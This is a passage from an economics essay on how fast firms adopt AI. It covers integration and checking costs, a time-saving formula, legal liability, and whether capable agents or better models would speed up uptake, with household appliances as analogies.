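
Unlike many household appliances, software needs no plumbing or kitchen space, which clearly helped chatbots gain users quickly. But a firm that wants AI to handle its invoices or inspect its products must connect the AI to its records, adapt it to its own products and find out where it makes mistakes.

The Brookings article estimates that firms could profitably automate only 23% of the work that computer vision could affect, measured by workers' pay. Acemoglu used this figure for AI as a whole. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The share rises to as much as 88% if suppliers develop one system for a whole industry and charge competitive prices.

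General-purpose AI models closely resemble the second case. The bakery could now photograph a bag of flour and ask a chatbot about it for almost nothing. If firms could profitably automate 88% of the affected tasks instead of 23%, Acemoglu's estimate would rise from 0.1 points a year to about 0.4. The 23% figure also covers a technology that firms had to customise at great expense, so it probably overstates the cost of installing AI today.

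Checking the AI's work is harder to avoid. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, checking the AI's version takes c minutes, and the person has to redo the whole task in a share e of cases. Using the AI then saves

60 − c − 60e minutes per task.

Suppose an AI does a task that would take a person an hour, and the person checks the result and redoes the task if the AI failed. If checking takes ten minutes and the AI fails one time in five, the person saves an average of 38 minutes per task. If checking takes 45 minutes, because the person has to work through the problem again, the saving falls to three minutes. Cutting failures to one in fifty raises it only to about 14 minutes. People get most of the possible saving only when they stop checking every case.

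A firm may not be free to stop checking an AI's work. If a doctor, accountant or engineer is legally responsible for the result, they may have to examine it however rarely the AI is wrong. *GATE* mentions lawyers and judges, in discussing its limitations, as occupations that regulation might protect from automation. The robot vacuum owner who would not run the machine while he was out could have decided to take the risk, but a hospital may need the law to change first.

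### Agents that do their own integration

More capable AI might remove much of this work. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could connect a firm's databases, write instructions for the staff and test the new system overnight. Some writers compare such an AI to a skilled immigrant, who can find a job and become useful within weeks without anyone redesigning the economy. If that comparison is right, forecasts should be based on how fast firms hire people rather than how fast households adopted appliances.

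The automatic washing machine gives this argument some support, because better engineering removed most of the supervision that a wringer machine needed. A capable agent could reduce obstacles to adoption such as effort, lack of knowledge and the cost of adapting software. If it did, forecasts that copy the dishwasher's adoption curve would be far too slow.

But an immigrant usually fills an existing job, in a firm that knows how to supervise people and whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. A firm that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would have to decide which agents could spend money, who would answer for their mistakes and what the remaining employees should do. An agent could draft these rules, but managers, insurers and perhaps regulators would have to accept them.

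Some of the necessary knowledge may not exist yet either. Owners of electrified factories took decades to find the layouts that made the most of electric motors. A capable AI could suggest a good layout much sooner. But Narayanan argues in his slides that AI can no longer progress just by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. That takes time if each attempt means running a real hospital or factory differently for several months.

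An economy can absorb a few skilled newcomers in weeks because they are few, but this does not show that it could absorb as many AI agents as it has workers as quickly. Cowen adds that where people and AI work closely together, the weakest member of the team may determine the result, so making the AI more capable improves the result less and less. This argument does not apply to firms that can operate without the people.

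### Missing capability

The last reply is that today's slow adoption shows only that AI isn't good enough yet. Most families were right not to buy the expensive microwave oven of 1955, and many bought one when it became small and cheap. If most firms are in the same position now, the current pace of AI adoption is weak evidence of how fast they would adopt a much better AI.

In many jobs, AI that can do nine out of ten steps of a task may save little time if a person has to take over at an unpredictable moment. A large improvement could then cause a sudden jump in use, as the countertop oven eventually did. Forecasters who expect such an improvement in 2027 should therefore give less weight to adoption figures from 2024–26 than those who expect AI to improve gradually.

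However, missing capability does not easily explain why the time each weekly user saves at work has hardly grown as models have improved. Newer users may have less to gain, but people may also have kept using better models for the same small tasks, or spent the extra time saved checking the output. People sometimes ignore a machine that is good enough and already paid for, as many owners of working dishwashers do.

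Researchers could tell these explanations apart by choosing tasks that AI already does more cheaply than people, including the cost of checking and mistakes, and recording how many firms give those tasks to AI within two years. If nearly all the firms do, slow adoption elsewhere probably means that AI isn't yet worth using there, and better models should spread quickly. If most don't, even much more capable AI may take a decade or more to change how ordinary firms work.
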